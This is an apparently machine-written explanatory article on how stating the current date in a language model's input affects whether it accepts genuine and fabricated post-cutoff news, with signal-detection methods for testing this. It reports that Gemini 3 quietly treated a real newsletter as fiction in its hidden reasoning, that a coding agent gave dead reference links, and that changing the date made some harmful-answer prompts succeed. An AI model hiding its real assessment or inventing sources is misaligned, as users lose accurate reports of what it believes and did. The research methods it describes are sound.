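# Giving language models the current date and dated sources: effects on their acceptance of recent facts

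## Why models reject recent facts, and where a date can enter

A large language model produces text piece by piece, picking each piece by how probable it is after everything that came before. Its training text stops at some date, but people go on using the model for a year or more afterwards and ask about officeholders, products and laws that the text never mentions. Models often handle such questions badly. When a user shows one a true report of a recent event, it may answer that the report is a mistake, a hypothetical or a fake. Developers have responded by adding today's date to the model's input, reminding the model when its training data end, and attaching dates to the documents they give it. However, a model that accepts more genuine news may also accept more invented news.

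### Training and the knowledge cutoff

Developers train a model in stages. During pretraining, the model predicts each next token (a word or a fragment of one) in passages from a huge corpus. The training software then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. The result is a base model, which can continue any text but is poor at conversation. So developers fine-tune it on examples in the form of messages, usually beginning with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. According to *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, whose software many developers use to run models, even a chat model only continues a sequence of tokens, and the conversation is one long text.

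A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which it has little or no training data, and a post-cutoff fact is one that became true after that date. Developers usually declare a stated cutoff, which can differ from the effective cutoff found by testing the model's knowledge. OpenAI gives June 2024 for its downloadable gpt-oss models, but *LLMLagBench* (2025) used time-sensitive questions to put the end of the larger model's reliable knowledge at September 2023, and the model's own answer was September 2021. Such gaps arise partly because web crawls contain text that does not match the date on the crawl, as *Dated Data* (2024) showed.

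A model's weights don't change after training, so they can't track the current date. As a contributor to Google's developer forum wrote in *Time craziness from the past* (2025), "Time stops when the model training concludes". A chat model that receives no date will still usually name a year if asked, and that year tends to be near the end of its training data.

In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford (2026) traced where models get the current year. One of their tests infers it from verb tense, without asking about the present. They gave models unfinished sentences of the form "In 1960 there" and compared the probability of a past-tense verb (was, were) with that of a present or future one (is, are, will). The past tense is more probable for early years, and the first year for which it becomes less probable is taken as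 the model's implied present. Across 13 base models, this implied year differed from the actual end of the training data by 0.85 years on average.

The researchers also showed how the training text produces this. OLMo 2 is a model family with public training data, pretrained first on a broad web corpus and then on a smaller curated mix. Counting the verb forms that follow "In [year] there" in that text gave a current year of 2020 for the web corpus and 2024 for the curated mix. Between the same two stages, the year treated as current moved from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller of two OLMo 2 models and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger. People write about their own year in the present tense, and the models reproduce that pattern without being taught what year it is.

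Before fine-tuning, asking a model directly what year it is gives much less consistent results. Across ten wordings of the question, the smaller base model's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of fifteen years. After supervised fine-tuning, it answered 2023 to all ten, which was both the year its training data ended and the most frequent year in the fine-tuning examples. When van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the model on the same examples with every year shifted by a fixed amount, the copies' answers shifted by that amount too. With no years in the examples, the model answered 2021. So the model's verb tense comes from pretraining, while its answer to a direct question comes mostly from fine-tuning. In an ordinary model, the years they indicate are within about a year of each other.

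Without information about the current date, a model whose training data end in January 2026 will tend to answer in December 2026 as if it were still January, or even 2025. It may then treat a report about November as a description of the future. Training text contains few accurate past-tense accounts of the future, but it does contain forecasts, fiction and typing errors, which is probably why models label recent facts as one of these. The problem also occurs outside questions about news. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user converting a website with one of Google's coding agents reported that the agent offered to add references for some claims about a war, supplied links that led nowhere, and then explained that it had taken 2026 to be the future.

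### Where a date can enter a request

For every answer, the application sends the model a complete text, called the request, and the model answers using only that text and its weights. A date therefore has an effect only if it appears in the request. It can appear in six places, and the person who types the question usually sees only some of them.

Before a conversation reaches the model, a chat template, which is a piece of code that ships with the model, turns it into a single string. The template labels each message with a role (system, user, assistant, and in some models a role for tool output), and it can insert its own text, including a date that it reads from the computer's clock. In the format for Meta's *Llama 3.1*, the system message opens with the line "Cutting Knowledge Date: December 2023", followed by a line with today's date. OpenAI's format for gpt-oss has a similar pair of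 lines. One developer, chrisjcundy, objected in *Way to disable date-dependent formatting in `chat_template`?* that inserting the date makes a model's output depend on the day someone runs it.

Providers of closed models can do the same on their own servers. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) left the system prompt of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 empty, and the model could still give the current date because OpenAI adds it where the user can't see it. This hidden text can also be wrong. In *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, a developer, dmarkin, found that GPT-5.4 gave its cutoff as June 2024, cited its system prompt as the source, and would not confirm later facts. OpenAI's documentation listed the cutoff as 31 August 2025.

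A date usually goes in the system prompt, which is text that a developer or provider places before the conversation, generally without showing it to the user. Anthropic publishes some of the system prompts for its Claude apps. The English prompt of 9 November 2026 on Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), an Indonesian-language documentation page, contains a slot that software fills with the current date and time. The slot is in a sentence that instructs Claude to answer as a well-informed person from January 2026, its cutoff, would when talking to someone from the current date. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, updates to these prompts do not apply to the company's API, the interface through which other software calls the model. Developers who build on the API therefore have to supply a date themselves.

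A system prompt can include recent events as well as the date. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who tracks Anthropic's prompts, quoted a passage from the system prompt for Claude Opus 5. The passage describes how Anthropic suspended access to another of its models, Claude Fable 5, on 12 June 2026 to comply with US export controls and restored it on 1 July. Anthropic included the passage so that Claude Opus 5 would confirm these events, which are missing from its training data.

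Users can also write the date into the question, or it may appear in an earlier turn of the conversation, because the application resends the whole exchange each time. That earlier date may be outdated, since someone who reopens a chat after a week sends last week's date along with the new question. A cutoff given earlier may also no longer apply, because users of the Claude apps can switch models mid-conversation. Anthropic's prompt for Opus 4.7 therefore warns that earlier messages with a different cutoff may be accurate.

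The remaining places where a date can enter depend on software around the model. Many chat models can call tools, which Hugging Face's *Tool use* defines as functions that the user supplies and the model can choose to call, such as a calculator. The tool's output goes back to the model as part of the next request. A clock tool returns the date, and web search results may include one.

In retrieval, software looks up passages in a collection or on the web and adds them to the request. A dated source is a retrieved document that the model receives together with its publication or revision date. One common format for passing documents to a chat template has fields for the title and text but none for a date, so the developer has to write the date into one of those two fields.

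The table below shows an invented request sent on 3 July 2026 to a model with a January 2026 cutoff. The user asks whether Claude Fable 5 is available. Bold type marks the date in each place.

| Place | Who puts the date there | Text in the request |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template | Code that ships with the model | Knowledge cutoff: January 2026. Current date: **3 July 2026** |
| System prompt | The developer | You advise customers of a software firm. Today is **Friday, 3 July 2026**. |
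| Earlier turn | The user, a day before | It's **2 July** and I'm choosing a model for a new project. |
| Question | The user | As of **3 July 2026**, can I use Claude Fable 5? |
| Tool result | A clock function | **2026-07-03**, 09:14 |
| Retrieved document | The retrieval software | Published **1 July 2026**. Anthropic has restored access to Claude Fable 5. |

Real requests rarely fill every row, and the entries can disagree, as the stale date in the earlier turn shows. They also provide different information. A clock reading gives the present day, but a document's date gives only the day it was published. If that date is correct, a model can infer that the present day is no earlier.

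### Two errors, and doubt about the date

A model can reject a genuine report in a request if the event happened after its training cutoff. BusinessGhana reported that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, had early access to Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025, and the model told him the year was still 2024.

What a model learned before its cutoff can make this worse. The system prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was the president and had taken office on 20 January 2025. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, attributed the need for this sentence to the model's cutoff and its training on Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election; without the sentence, the model would deny that Trump was president. In effect, it could mistake the true report for the earlier false claim. Anthropic dropped the sentence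 for Opus 4.7, which has a later cutoff. Adding a sentence for each event is workable for a presidency but not for the thousands of smaller things that happen in a year.

The opposite error is to accept a fabricated report. A model's weights contain nothing about events after its training cutoff, so they cannot directly determine whether a report of those events is true. Rejecting all such reports would protect a model from forgeries but make it useless for news, while accepting all of them would leave it believing whatever the documents said. A rise in the number of true reports a model accepts is therefore weak evidence of improvement unless the model has also been tested on false ones, because it may simply have become more likely to accept any report.

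In principle a date can do better than that, because it removes one bad reason for disbelief, that the event seems to lie in the future, and leaves other reasons in place, such as a dubious source or a clash with other documents. A model can also avoid both errors by declining to judge. When the model cannot search, Anthropic's prompt for Opus 4.7 tells it to neither confirm nor deny claims about events after January 2026 that it cannot verify. The drawback is that the user gets no verdict on true reports either.

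A model can also doubt the date itself, and it may say so in its answer or only in the reasoning it writes before answering. The post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a case of the second kind, in which a user had Gemini 3 edit a nonfiction newsletter and the model decided in its reasoning to treat the text as a "purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date". The edited text can still look normal in such cases, so a developer who reads only that text may conclude that the model accepted the date.

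## What a date should change, and how to measure whether it does

A model that rejects a true report because it has no memory of the event is often reasoning soundly. A regular newspaper reader will likewise doubt a claim that a president was assassinated three years ago, because they would surely have heard about it at the time. This reasoning fails only when the event is too recent to appear in the model's training data, and a stated date should correct that mistake. Probability theory shows what else, if anything, the date should change, and therefore what a test of its effects has to measure.

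### When not remembering is evidence

Gentner and Collins (1981) studied this kind of inference in people in *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge*. They gave 14 students short scenarios and asked them to rate how likely something was, from −5 (certainly not) to +5 (certainly). In one scenario, a niece had seen an oriole and a starling, and the students rated how likely it was that she had also seen a robin. Some versions added that the niece did not remember ever seeing a robin. Across all scenarios, a memory gap like this lowered the mean rating from 1.26 to −0.78.

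The size of the drop depended on the person's expertise and on how memorable the missing item was. The mean rating fell to −1.46 for an expert on the subject but only to −0.10, close to neutral, for a novice. Ratings for memorable items such as robins fell from 2.39 to −0.97, while ratings for forgettable items such as wrens fell from 0.12 to −0.59. A language model is in the expert's position for a widely reported event before its cutoff, because its training data probably contain many texts about the event.

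*The epistemology of absence-based inference* (Pedersen and Kallestrup, 2013) builds on the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's five conditions for reliably inferring that something didn't happen from not having heard about it. Roughly, a source must exist, cover the topic reliably, have had time to pick up the news, and have stayed silent, and the news must be such that it would have reached the person if the source had carried it. An event after a model's training cutoff fails the condition about time, which Goldberg calls the "sufficient interval condition". The model's training data may cover politics thoroughly, but they stop before the event happened.

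Bayes' rule turns this into numbers. Before searching its memory, a model gives a report some prior probability of being genuine. Finding no memory of the event changes that probability to:

P(genuine | no memory) = P(genuine) × P(no memory | genuine) ÷ P(no memory)

The denominator, P(no memory), covers both ways of drawing a blank: the report is genuine and the model missed the event, or the report is a fabrication. Suppose that 9 in 10 reports are genuine. Suppose too that the event is a big one from before the cutoff, so that the chance of having no memory of it is only 0.02. For a fabrication the chance is 1, because nobody can remember something that never happened. The result is:

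0.9 × 0.02 ÷ (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.018 ÷ 0.118 ≈ 0.15

So the model should reject a report that it would otherwise have believed. If it knows that the event came after its cutoff, the chance of having no memory of a genuine event rises from 0.02 to 1, and the probability that the report is true becomes 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9. This equals the model's prior, because missing memory is no longer evidence against the report.

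These figures are invented, but changing them shows when a date matters. It matters little for minor events. If a model fails to remember 60% of genuine small events from before its cutoff, a missing memory lowers the probability that the event happened only from 0.9 to 0.84. A date also matters much less if the model is already unsure when the event happened. A model that sees even a 10% chance that the big event came after its cutoff should put the probability that it happened at about 0.52, so it should confidently reject the event only if it is nearly certain that the event would predate its cutoff. Models without a date can get close to that certainty, because they usually take the present to be within a year of the end of their training data.

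The date also raises the probability of a fabricated report from 0.15 to 0.9, because the model has no memory of the invented event either. It removes the objection that a November event lies in the future, whether the event is real or invented. Missing memory multiplies the odds of every big report by 0.02, and the date removes that factor from all of them, so their order from most to least believable stays the same. A date alone should therefore make a model more ready to accept reports without changing its discrimination, its ability to separate genuine reports from fabricated ones.

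A date could do more in a few ways. A model that has the date can detect a chronological error in a forgery, such as the result of an election that has not yet taken place. A date can also help with a mixture of old and new events, because the model can treat a major event it does not recall as suspect if it happened before the cutoff, but not if it happened later. Real models also do not apply Bayes' rule step by step, and may respond to a date in ways that the argument does not predict. These possibilities have to be tested.

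### Building the test

The basic test needs genuine and fabricated reports of events after the model's training cutoff. The model is given each report twice, in separate requests, once with the current date and once without. For each condition, the genuine acceptance rate is the share of genuine reports that the model treats as true, and the false acceptance rate is the share of fabricated reports that it treats as true. The model also answers questions about unchanged facts, such as the capital of a country, under both conditions. These answers should stay the same, so any change is either a side effect of the date or noise.

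The genuine events have to be new to the model, and a developer's stated cutoff is weak evidence of that. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), researchers started with 20 candidate events for testing OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They asked the model when each event happened, whether it had reliable knowledge of it, and which specific facts it could recall. They excluded the 12 events it knew reliably. Without this check, more than half of the test would have measured memory. The method depends on the model's own account of what it knows, so questions with checkable answers are safer. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, a study of how fake news articles affect forecasting systems, Zhang and Stadie (2026) asked their five models about 20 dated events from 2026 before each test period. Every model answered "unknown" to all of them.

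The fabrications should match the genuine reports in topic, style and surprise. Otherwise the model being tested can tell them apart by a feature unrelated to truth. The simplest method is to write each fabrication as a counterpart to a real report. *LiveFact* (2026), a benchmark for detecting fake news, includes a prompt for this, which gives a language model a real event and the evidence for it and asks for a realistic one- or two-sentence claim with invented details that the evidence does not support. If a model writes the fabrications, it should also rewrite the genuine reports so that the styles match.

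Fabricated articles need checking too, because an invented event may actually have happened. Zhang and Stadie had a model they were not testing write each article, then checked its style automatically, searched the web for any real report of the event, and had a human review it. Even so, a detector of machine-written text placed about a third of their articles on stock questions outside the range of genuine news.

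Research on people shows how results can mislead without matching. *Bad News* is an online game that teaches players to recognise misinformation, and early studies found that players trusted fake headlines less after playing. Other researchers reanalysed the data and found that, in all but two cases, players had become more sceptical of headlines in general and no better at telling true from false. In one of the exceptions, the true headlines had been so widely covered that players already rated them near the top of the scale.

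The other exception came from a study of 1,002 people in India, who saw one set of headlines before the game and a different set afterwards. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) repeated the study with 150 Indian participants. Half of them saw the two sets in the reverse order, and the improvement disappeared. The later headlines in the original study may have been easier to judge. A developer who tests one prompt on October's news and a new prompt on November's makes the same mistake. Developers can easily avoid it, because separate requests to a model share no memory and every report can be tested under every condition.

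The chat template or the provider may add a date to the condition that is meant to have none. The templates for IBM's Granite and Mistral's models put the date in a default system message, so a developer who supplies any system prompt replaces that message and removes the date without noticing. With open models, developers can check for both problems by printing the complete text that reaches the model in each condition. With closed models, a condition without a date may be impossible, and the test can then only compare the provider's date with the provider's date plus the developer's own line.

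The wording of the question also affects the rates. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether using a tool was a wise choice in a given situation, and most answered "yes" too rarely. They then reversed the question (for example, "Is using the tool a mistake?"), so that "no" favoured using it. For four of 16 models, the apparent caution was mostly a bias towards the word "no", while the other 12 stayed cautious under either wording. A news test should therefore ask in half of its requests whether a report is genuine, and in the other half whether it is fabricated.

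Asking a model directly whether a report is true also differs from ordinary use, in which someone asks for a summary or a forecast based on the report. Zhang and Stadie's models flagged nearly every fabricated article when asked about it directly, yet most of the forecasts they made from those articles relied on the invented event. It is worth including both kinds of task and recording separately the cases in which the model declines to judge, because counting those as non-acceptance would make a model that has become more careful look the same as one that has become more dismissive.

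### Separating discrimination from readiness to accept

The test should measure separately how well a model distinguishes true reports from false ones and how readily it accepts reports in general. Accuracy, the share of all reports that the model classifies correctly, combines the two. In *GeoContext* (2026), a test of whether models confirm false claims about locations, a model that answers "no" to everything scores perfectly on the false items but does not distinguish true claims from false ones. On a benchmark for deciding when to call a tool, Dong and colleagues found that two models had almost equal accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, but opposite behaviour. One rarely called the tool, even when it should have, and the other called it most of the time, including when it should not have.

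Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates the two. It assumes that every report produces some amount of evidence and that the observer says yes when the evidence passes a threshold. Genuine reports produce more evidence on average, but the two kinds overlap. Discrimination, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Both come from the two acceptance rates:

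d′ = z(genuine acceptance) − z(false acceptance)

c = −(z(genuine acceptance) + z(false acceptance)) ÷ 2

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the mean of a normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.45) is −0.13 and z(0.05) is −1.64. A d′ of zero means that the model accepts fabrications as often as genuine reports. A positive c means that it needs a lot of evidence before accepting a report, and a negative c means that it accepts reports too easily. The value of c therefore falls as the model becomes readier to accept reports.

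The table applies these formulas to an invented example with 200 genuine and 200 fabricated reports. Prompts A and B both state the date but differ in their other instructions. The last column is the share of accepted reports that would be false if 1 in 20 reports reaching the model were fabricated.

| Condition | Genuine accepted | Fabricated accepted | d′ | c | False among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
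| No date | 45% | 5% | 1.52 | 0.89 | 0.6% |
| Prompt A | 75% | 18% | 1.59 | 0.12 | 1.2% |
| Prompt B | 75% | 6% | 2.23 | 0.44 | 0.4% |

On genuine reports alone, the two prompts look equally good. Prompt A has had the effect the Bayesian argument predicts, leaving d′ almost the same as without a date and reducing c by more than three quarters. Accuracy alone would not show this. It rises from 70% to 78.5% for prompt A only because the original threshold was too strict for a test with equal numbers of genuine and false reports. Prompt B has also improved discrimination, so something in it must have helped the model judge the reports themselves, such as an instruction to check a report's dates against one another.

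Whether prompt A is an improvement depends on how common fabrications are. If 50 of 1,000 reports are fabricated, the model without a date accepts about 428 genuine reports and 2 or 3 fabricated ones. With prompt A, it accepts about 713 genuine reports and 9 fabricated ones. Many developers would tolerate six or seven more fabrications to gain 285 genuine reports. If half of the reports were fabricated, as might happen when someone deliberately floods a search index, 10% of the reports accepted without a date would be false, compared with about 19% with prompt A and about 7% with prompt B.

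A strict threshold for accepting reports can make a model look worse at telling genuine ones from fabricated ones than it is. When Zhang and Stadie gave four models the date and showed them single passages, the models flagged 98% of the fabricated passages, but also 46% of the genuine ones. Those rates give a d′ of about 2.1 and a c of about 0.96, so the models separated the two kinds well but set a very strict threshold for accepting a passage. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries, found that people also separate true from false news well and are slightly better at doubting false news than at believing true news.

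The size of c is meaningful only within its own test. Dong and colleagues point out that a criterion calculated from right and wrong answers depends on the benchmark's mix of examples, so zero does not mean the same thing on different benchmarks. If c is 0.4 on one set of reports and 0.1 on another, the difference may only reflect how believable the reports are. Changes in c on the same reports are comparable, and a test of dates needs those changes.

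The formulas also assume that the evidence from genuine reports varies as much as the evidence from fabricated ones. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested this equal-variance assumption on 168,000 answers to factual questions from three small models, using the probability each model assigned to its own answer as the evidence. The assumption failed in all 42 conditions. If the two kinds of evidence varied equally, z(genuine acceptance) would change by 1 for each unit of change in z(false acceptance) as the threshold moves, but Cacioli's values were between 0.52 and 0.84.

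If the same were true of news reports, d′ would mislead. With a value of 0.6, if the invented model without a date loosened its threshold until it accepted 18% of fabrications, its acceptance of genuine reports would rise only to about 62%. Its d′ would fall from 1.52 to 1.23, although its ability had not changed. Prompt A's 75% would then be a real improvement in discrimination that does not show in the nearly constant d′. Cacioli studied quiz questions and models from 2023 and 2024, so the values may not carry over to current models and news.

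Instead of asking for a yes or no, the developer can ask the model to rate from 0 to 100 how likely each report is to be genuine, then calculate the acceptance rates for genuine and fabricated reports at every threshold. Plotting one rate against the other gives a curve. The area under it, called the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen genuine report gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen fabrication. Calculating it requires no assumption about how the evidence varies. The AUC is 0.5 for a model that cannot tell the two kinds of report apart and 1 for a model that separates them perfectly.

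Rates of exactly 0% or 100% make z infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of reports accepted and 1 to the total. If a model accepts none of 200 fabrications, its corrected false acceptance rate is 0.25%, and z is −2.81.

Cacioli's study also shows why the prediction about dates needs a test. Cacioli expected temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses tokens, to move the threshold but not discrimination. The prediction was based on an analogy with experiments on people, and Cacioli registered it before collecting any data. Temperature moved both, and a date could do the same.

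The effect of the date line can be compared with that of a sentence that should change only the model's threshold. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how models tell AI-written text from human writing, added a sentence stating that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. This should change how readily a model says "AI" but not how well it discriminates between the two. In a news test, the equivalent is to tell the model that 9 in 10 of the reports are genuine. If the date line raises d′ no more than this sentence does, it has probably only made the model more willing to say yes.

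### Answers that change with any date

A date also changes answers that have nothing to do with dates. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) measured this in six open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters, on four benchmarks covering multiple-choice questions, school mathematics, following instructions and writing code. They set the models to always pick the most probable token, so that repeated runs with the same date gave identical text. Then they changed only the date, using nine plausible evaluation dates between 2024 and 2026.

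Between two such dates, a median of 6.6% of the test items switched between correct and incorrect. The average was 2.7% for the most stable model, Mistral's, and 15.9% for the least stable, SmolLM3. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3%, about as many as changing the batch size, the number of requests processed together. For example, when the smallest Llama model had to find the zeros of x² + 1 in arithmetic where 2 counts as 0, it found none with the date 10 February 2025 but correctly gave x = 1 with 12 February.

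Most of these switches don't show up in total scores because they largely cancel out. The median change in accuracy between two dates was 2.3 points, about what chance would produce on 96 items if each switch were equally likely to go either way. The two Llama models lost much more accuracy at dates outside 2024–2026 that the researchers had deliberately searched for. These losses came mostly from refusals that depended partly on the line stating the model's cutoff.

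Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran nine open models with every date of 2024 in the system prompt and compared each model's best and worst days. The gap averaged 2.5 points on multiple-choice questions, with a maximum of 6, and 7.75 points on school mathematics, with a maximum of 14. These gaps are between the extremes of a whole year, so two ordinary days should differ by less. GPT-5.1, a closed model, varied by up to 4 points within one week in December 2025.

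No date was reliably better than another. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared pairs of models, a given date moved both in the same direction 51% of the time, about what chance would give. Asking one model to reason step by step made it more sensitive to the date, probably because an early difference in wording affects everything the model writes afterward. Accuracy varied as much across six rewordings of the system prompt as it did across dates. A test of dates should therefore include a condition that replaces the date with an irrelevant line, since any new line may change some verdicts.

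Neither study measured whether models accept news, and neither included the strongest models of late 2026. A developer can use their figures as a guide to the noise to look for, and can measure the noise in a particular model directly with the test's unchanged facts.

For a rough calculation, suppose verdicts on news switch as often as the median item did in Zahran and colleagues' study. About 13 of 200 genuine reports would then get a different verdict between two arbitrary dates. If each change is equally likely to go either way, the net change has a standard deviation of √13, or 3.6 reports (1.8 points), so the acceptance rate could move 3 or 4 points by chance. In the invented example, the rise from 45% to 75% is 60 reports, far outside this range. The rise in false acceptance from 5% to 6% with prompt B is two reports, which is within it.

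A paired test compares how many reports switch in each direction when the date is added. Suppose 10 of the 200 genuine reports go from rejected to accepted, and 3 go the other way. Acceptance rises by 3.5 points, but if the date had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 3 would still occur about 9% of the time. Zahran and colleagues used this test, the exact McNemar test, to compare dates.

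Measuring discrimination takes more reports than measuring acceptance, because d′ depends heavily on the small number of fabrications that a model accepts. In the example, the 95% interval for d′ runs from about 1.2 to 1.9 without a date and from about 1.9 to 2.6 with prompt B, so the difference between them is probably real. The difference of 0.07 between prompt A and no date has a margin of about 0.44 either way, so 200 reports of each kind could not rule out a moderate gain or loss. Detecting a true difference of 0.3 with 80% probability would take roughly 900 of each kind, or somewhat fewer if the test compares the same reports in both conditions. A test on 50 reports that finds no change in d′ is therefore very weak evidence that there is none.

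Repeating the test with several dates averages out changes in verdict caused by choosing one arbitrary date. All the dates must be later than the newest report, or the model will be right to object that an event lies in the future. Eight or ten dates spread over the following month would be enough to show the variation, with the same dates used for every prompt under comparison. Extra dates can't replace extra reports, because they only show how stable the verdicts are on one set of reports, which may be unusually easy or hard.

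It is also a mistake to build the test from reports that the model has already rejected. Zahran and colleagues took 786 prompts that had made a Llama model produce harmful answers under one date and reran them under eight other plausible dates. More than half failed under at least one new date, but only 2.5% failed under all eight. Many of the successes had been borderline, and a different date was enough to reverse them. Rejected news reports would probably behave the same way. If a developer collects them from user complaints and adds a date, the model will accept some of them whichever date is added, and the fix will look better than it is.

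Developers should also store the exact date string with every answer, since they often cannot reconstruct it later. None of the 11 widely used evaluation tools that Zahran and colleagues checked sets a fixed date by default. For one public leaderboard, they found in the logs that the model had received 26 July 2024, its template's fallback date, in a run on 27 September. Of 16 published papers that used models with clock-reading templates, none stated the date in its prompts, although 10 gave the temperature or an equivalent setting. If a provider adds the date on its own servers, developers cannot control it, so the best they can do is run all the conditions on the same day to keep the hidden date the same.

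## Stating the current date: what it changes in the model and what it leaves alone

The case for stating the date assumes that the model will use it, for example by working out from a December date that a November event came after its cutoff. Van Adrichem and colleagues, the Stanford group that traced the year a model treats as current to its training data, also tried several ways to change that year. A date in the prompt often corrected the year a model gave when asked what year it was, but it rarely corrected the tense the model used for other years.

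### The year a model states and the year its verbs imply

A model's declarative year is the year it gives when asked what year it is. Its associative year is the year that its verbs imply after "In [year] there". Suppose that after "In 2022 there", a model gives past verb forms a 70% probability and present and future forms a combined 25%. Suppose the figures are 55% and 40% for 2023, and 40% and 55% for 2024. The model's associative year is then 2024, the first of these years for which present and future forms are more likely than past ones.

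The two years come from different stages of training but usually agree closely, so they look like a single piece of knowledge. To test this, van Adrichem and colleagues intervened in the larger OLMo 2 model while it was running.

A model processes text in layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The researchers ran two sentences with different years, such as 1960 and 2040, and copied part of the activations at the year from one run into the other. If that part encodes the year, copying it from the 2040 run should make the model continue the 1960 sentence with "will". In layers 4 to 22, copying a single number, the position along one direction in the activations, was enough to switch the tense. The same search found no such direction in a model with random weights. Copying from a phrase without a year, "In summary there", did not switch the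 tense, but copying from four-digit numbers that were not years did, so the direction seems to respond to anything that looks like a year.

For the declarative year, the researchers switched off parts of the network and measured how the probability of the answer changed. They used four prompts, including "What is the date today?" and "Current year:", each in ten versions. The parts that mattered differed from one prompt to the next, so no single place in the network supplied the year. The most influential token was often the first one in the prompt, even when it had nothing to do with time, probably because models direct a lot of attention to the first token whatever it is.

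A model's factual knowledge reflects yet another year. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked the OLMo 2 models about 18 recurring events, such as which city hosted the most recent Summer Olympics. The base models gave the answer that was current at the end of their training data 4% of the time and an older answer that had once been correct 81% of the time. After fine-tuning, the models declined to answer 54% of the questions and gave the current answer to 25%. A model can give the year as 2023 and still name the 2012 Olympic host as the most recent, because text about older events has had longer to accumulate.

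The tense effect also seems to need an explicit year. Given "During the Summer Olympics in Los Angeles, there", which refers to 2028, the models still preferred the past tense. If the same holds for news, a model might treat an event as being in the future when a report mentions "November 2026", but not when the same report leaves out the year. A test set for dates should therefore include some reports both with and without the year.

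### What a date in the prompt moves

To test whether a prompt could update the two years, the researchers put the line "The current year is [target year]" in the system prompt of two copies of the smaller OLMo 2 model, for each year from 1900 to 2250. The copy with ordinary fine-tuning stated the target year 50.7% of the time and was off by 6.8 years on average. The other copy had seen the line "The current year is 2023" throughout its fine-tuning. It stated the target year 94.6% of the time and was off by 0.45 years on average, so it had learned to use the year in that line even though it had only seen 2023 there.

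The associative year matched the target in only 1.4% of cases for the first copy and 1.7% for the second. These percentages are low partly because most of the 351 targets are years that no developer would ever supply. The associative year always stayed between 2019 and 2030, so at most 12 targets could have matched, and the second copy matched six. A model whose verbs did not depend on the prompt would have matched exactly one. The verbs therefore seem to depend a little on the prompt for years close to the end of the training data, which are the years that matter in practice. However, six matches in one small model are weak evidence.

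Among the other models, the larger OLMo 2 and the Qwen 3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters stated the target year every time. The 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 did so 98.6% of the time, but the other three sizes, including the largest, did so only 23% to 30% of the time. These low scores probably overstate the problem, because a model that ignores "The current year is 1903" may still accept 2026. The associative year matched 0.6% of the time for the 4-billion Qwen model and 53% for the 27-billion one, the best result of any model. Larger models may be better at this, but Gemma 3 shows no such trend, and the study did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

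The researchers also tried two ways of changing the weights. Fine-tuning on examples with shifted years moved the declarative year as intended, but the associative year matched the target in only one of eight models. It came within three years of the target for 2017, 2029 and 2041, but for more distant targets it mostly fell back to around 2020. The second method, weight editing, directly alters a small set of weights to change a particular output. An edit aimed at the declarative year left the associative year at 2020 to 2023, and an edit aimed at the associative year left the declarative year at 2022 or 2023.

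The table gives results for five of the eight target years, all from versions of the smaller OLMo 2 model. Each cell has the declarative year, then the associative year. The prompt column is for the copy whose fine-tuning data included a year line.

| Target year | Year in the system prompt | Fine-tuning on shifted years | Edit aimed at the declarative year | Edit aimed at the associative year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
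| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2024 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

Van Adrichem and colleagues never showed a model a report and asked whether it was true. The idea that a model's verb tense habits lead it to reject recent news is therefore a guess, though a plausible one in some settings. A model that reasons before answering can use the declarative year explicitly. For example, if today is in December 2026 and the report is from November, it can work out that the event is in the past. A model that answers at once has less opportunity to do this, so its tendency to use "will" with certain years may matter more. If so, a date line should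 help more with reasoning switched on. A developer can check this by running the test of genuine and fabricated reports with reasoning on and off.

A developer can also repeat the Stanford tests on the model in use. To test the declarative year, they can ask the model for the year in several wordings, with and without the date line. To test the associative year, they can compare the verb probabilities after "In 2024 there", "In 2025 there" and so on, up to a few years past the real date. If the provider doesn't return probabilities, counting the verbs in repeated completions is a rough substitute. If the model states the right year but still writes "will" about last spring, asking it for the date is a poor check on whether the date line is working.

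### Choosing the newer of two known facts

Stating the date might also make a model more likely to answer with a newer fact than an outdated one. Training data cover many years, so a model often holds both an old fact and the one that replaced it, and it may answer with the old one.

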